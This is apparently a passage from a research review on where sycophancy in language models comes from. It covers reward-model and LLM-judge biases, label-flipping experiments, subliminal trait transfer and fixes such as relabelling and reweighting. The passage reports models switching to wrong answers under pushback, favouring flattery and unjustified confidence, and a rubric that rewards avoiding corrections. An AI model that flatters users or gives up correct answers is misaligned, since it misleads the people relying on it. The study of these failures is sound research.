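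For sycophancy, the reward models favoured agreeable rewrites slightly less often than people did, although they still disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of cases. LLM judges chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This gap matters to developers who use LLMs to label preference data. The rewrites mostly added gushing phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", so the test measures a preference for flattery more than a willingness to endorse false claims.

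Reward models also favour unjustified confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks. All five reward models they tested preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The hedged and unhedged versions of an answer differ only in certainty, and their correctness is known, so comparing them separates confidence from accuracy, which preference datasets usually can't do. But Fein and colleagues didn't compare the models with their training labels, so the result doesn't show that a principle about confidence would have predicted the bias.

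### Changing the labels

The most direct test of whether labels matter is to change them and retrain. Movva and colleagues did this with the strongest preference WIMHF found on Arena, which was against refusals. In many of the affected pairs, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the Arena votes. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, it picked the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then flipped the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was largest and trained the model again. With 1,000 labels flipped, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects, such as maths, didn't change significantly.

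Because the texts stayed the same, the change in labels must have caused the improvement. The experiment also shows that an extracted feature can locate the pairs responsible for a problem, which a written principle alone doesn't do. However, it concerns refusals, which are easy to recognise from the response alone. It also tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer an LLM would have become. And flipping a label teaches the opposite preference, so the gain is probably larger than the harm the original votes had done.

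*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for sycophancy. It uses OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data. In about half of the model's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no annotator involved.

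To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such lines:

| Training | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only, in which the model imitates example answers | 12% |
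| SFT, then DPO on the Qwen pairs | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the same pairs with every label reversed | 0.6% |

Here, the labels greatly changed the behaviour of the LLM itself. Yet an audit of these pairs would almost certainly have found nothing about agreement. Only 4% of the conversations in the full dataset have more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and in those both the chosen and rejected responses did what the user asked.

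### Traits that the pairs don't show

To find out where the sycophancy came from, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from different combinations of larger and smaller models. The best predictor of a trained model's sycophancy was

ln(sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses ÷ rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones)

This explained 76% of the variation. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. The natural log of that ratio is 3.1 for the original labels, and reversing the labels makes it −3.1. Training only to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters.

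An extraction method would probably have returned principles about accuracy and detail for these pairs, since a large model's answers are better than a tiny one's. Those principles would be true but wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer would have a better chance of catching it by testing the models that wrote the responses for sycophancy.

The dataset may be unusual in this respect. Blank and colleagues used a method to select the pairs most likely to make a model sycophantic. On the Qwen pairs, training on this selection made models hardly more sycophantic than training on a random one. On Tülu 2.5, a more typical preference dataset, the method's selection did produce more sycophantic models. When many different models write the responses, some pairs evidently contribute more to sycophancy than others, and an audit can find more.

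Training data can carry traits that are even harder to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that looked like a reference to owls. No principle about how two responses differ could have revealed this trait to a reader. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or a closely matched base model, so it can't easily explain the OLMo result, because OLMo and Qwen are different model families.

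### Sycophancy that was there before

Preference training may also get the blame for sycophancy that a model already had. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The Perez benchmark measures agreement with a user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice. The table shows the score after SFT and after preference training:

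| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Perez | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score by the end of SFT. The largest late increase on the Perez benchmark, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers and uses no preference labels.

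Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. In all three model families, the chosen responses activated it more than the rejected ones did. An auditor could reasonably have flagged this difference, but it would have been a false alarm for SmolLM3, because preference training didn't raise that model's score on any benchmark. The SFT data activated the direction about as strongly on average as the preference data, and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples, counting repeats.

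These results are a strong reason not to conclude that a dataset is biased because a model trained on it is sycophantic. They are weaker evidence about human annotators because, according to Blank and colleagues, LLM judges or a simple rule about model size decided most of the preference labels for OLMo 3, and LLM judges decided those for Tülu 3. Much of the SFT data also came from models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have entered the pipeline earlier.

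The two studies of OLMo 3 7B differ on how much DPO increases sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that the full DPO stage raised it from 12% to 32%, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 2 to 4 points. The tests probably explain most of the difference. Yang and colleagues used SycEval, whose rebuttals include arguments and citations, and the model already gave in to these 60% of the time after SFT. The bare "That's wrong!" used by Blank and colleagues swayed the model much less at that stage, which left more room for DPO to increase sycophancy.

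Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their test gives the model a prewritten moral verdict and presents it as the model's own. In one item, the user put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the prewritten verdict is that this was wrong in one run and acceptable in another. The user then disagrees, and Huang and Cai measure how much more often the model changes its verdict than after a neutral remark.

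In most lineages, models already gave in before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points when developers added instruction data late in pretraining. The median change from base model to released model was 11 points, an increase in some lineages and a decrease in others. The test counts giving up a wrong verdict as well as a right one, so it measures pliability more than sycophancy.

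An average sycophancy score also doesn't show which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for each released model from its earlier checkpoints. A score of 0 means a checkpoint's own pattern under pressure adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. For the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 7B, pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15, the SFT checkpoint 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. The DPO checkpoint is also closest to the finished model, which may account for part of its score. Still, a preference dataset could leave a model's average sycophancy unchanged while making it give in on different topics. For example, a developer who has flagged agreement about relationships should test the trained model on relationships and not rely on an overall score.

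### Harmless-sounding principles

A principle can make a model more agreeable without mentioning agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with rubrics, which are written grading instructions for an LLM judge. They started from 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite.

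Some of the rubrics gave the judge bad criteria for pleasant values. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, once for each rubric, using the judge's grades as the reward. After 1,000 steps, the models showed these average rates of inappropriate agreement:

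| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

The 2.95-point gap between the paired rubrics is small, but it appeared in all 20 pairs and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap was also still growing, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. Emphasising the values added only 2 points compared with the neutral rubric.

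The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a value that seems harmless can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens. It also used only one small model.

The wording of an extracted constitution matters most when a developer gives it to an LLM judge to label new pairs. "Select the more supportive response" may summarise annotators' preference for kindness, but a judge could apply it as an instruction not to correct anyone. An auditor who only searches for words like "agrees" would miss this principle. She could test it by having the judge apply it to pairs in which the user is wrong and counting how often the judge picks the response that goes along with the mistake.

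### Filtering, relabelling and rebalancing

A developer who has confirmed a harmful preference can remove the affected pairs, relabel them, or change the weight given to different kinds of pairs. Each of these remedies has either failed in at least one experiment or not been tested for sycophancy.

Filtering works only if identifiable pairs cause the problem. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs, using a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours, and sycophancy barely fell. Reversing all the labels eliminated it, but this is impractical because it trains the model to prefer the answers of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

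Relabelling worked for refusals on Arena because one feature picked out the bad labels. For agreement, the developer also has to know whether the user was right. Correcting the bad labels may still leave a misleading pattern, as the 1,000 cooking pairs from the section on agreement illustrate. The user was right in 800 of them and wrong in 200, and annotators wrongly rewarded agreement in 40 of those 200:

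| Treatment | Agreeing response wins, all pairs | Agreeing response wins, user wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 20% |
| Correct the 40 bad labels | 72% | 0% |
| Count each pair with a mistaken user four times | 55% | 20% |
| Both | 45% | 0% |

If a reward model can detect when users are wrong, it could learn from the corrected labels not to reward agreement in those cases. Otherwise, it would learn mainly that agreement wins 72% of the time. Rebalancing the data weakens that shortcut without changing any labels, but it also quadruples the weight of the 40 bad labels, so it works best combined with correcting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting data by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the topic, but they haven't trained a model on reweighted data.

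Another option is to add new pairs in which the rejected response shows the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having GPT-4o add a bias to the rejected response in existing pairs. After training on them, reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, because the models had already favoured sycophantic responses less than people did. Training against a wrongly flagged bias can therefore make a reward model worse.

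Developers can also correct the reward without changing the data. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the tap-water example, it is 0.41, exactly the reward gained by agreeing. They haven't tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable detector of both agreement and false beliefs. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in reward models' internal activity that corresponds to hedging. Afterwards, the models scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on the rest, which is close to ideal. The same method did not work for sycophancy, apparently because no single direction captures it.

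A model may learn its preference labels successfully and still not behave as intended. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a comparison model, Qwen3-8B, to endorse users' actions as often as people do. They used DPO on preferences inferred from human replies to the same prompts. The training statistics showed that the model was learning to rank the pairs as intended, but it still missed the target endorsement rate on new open-ended questions.
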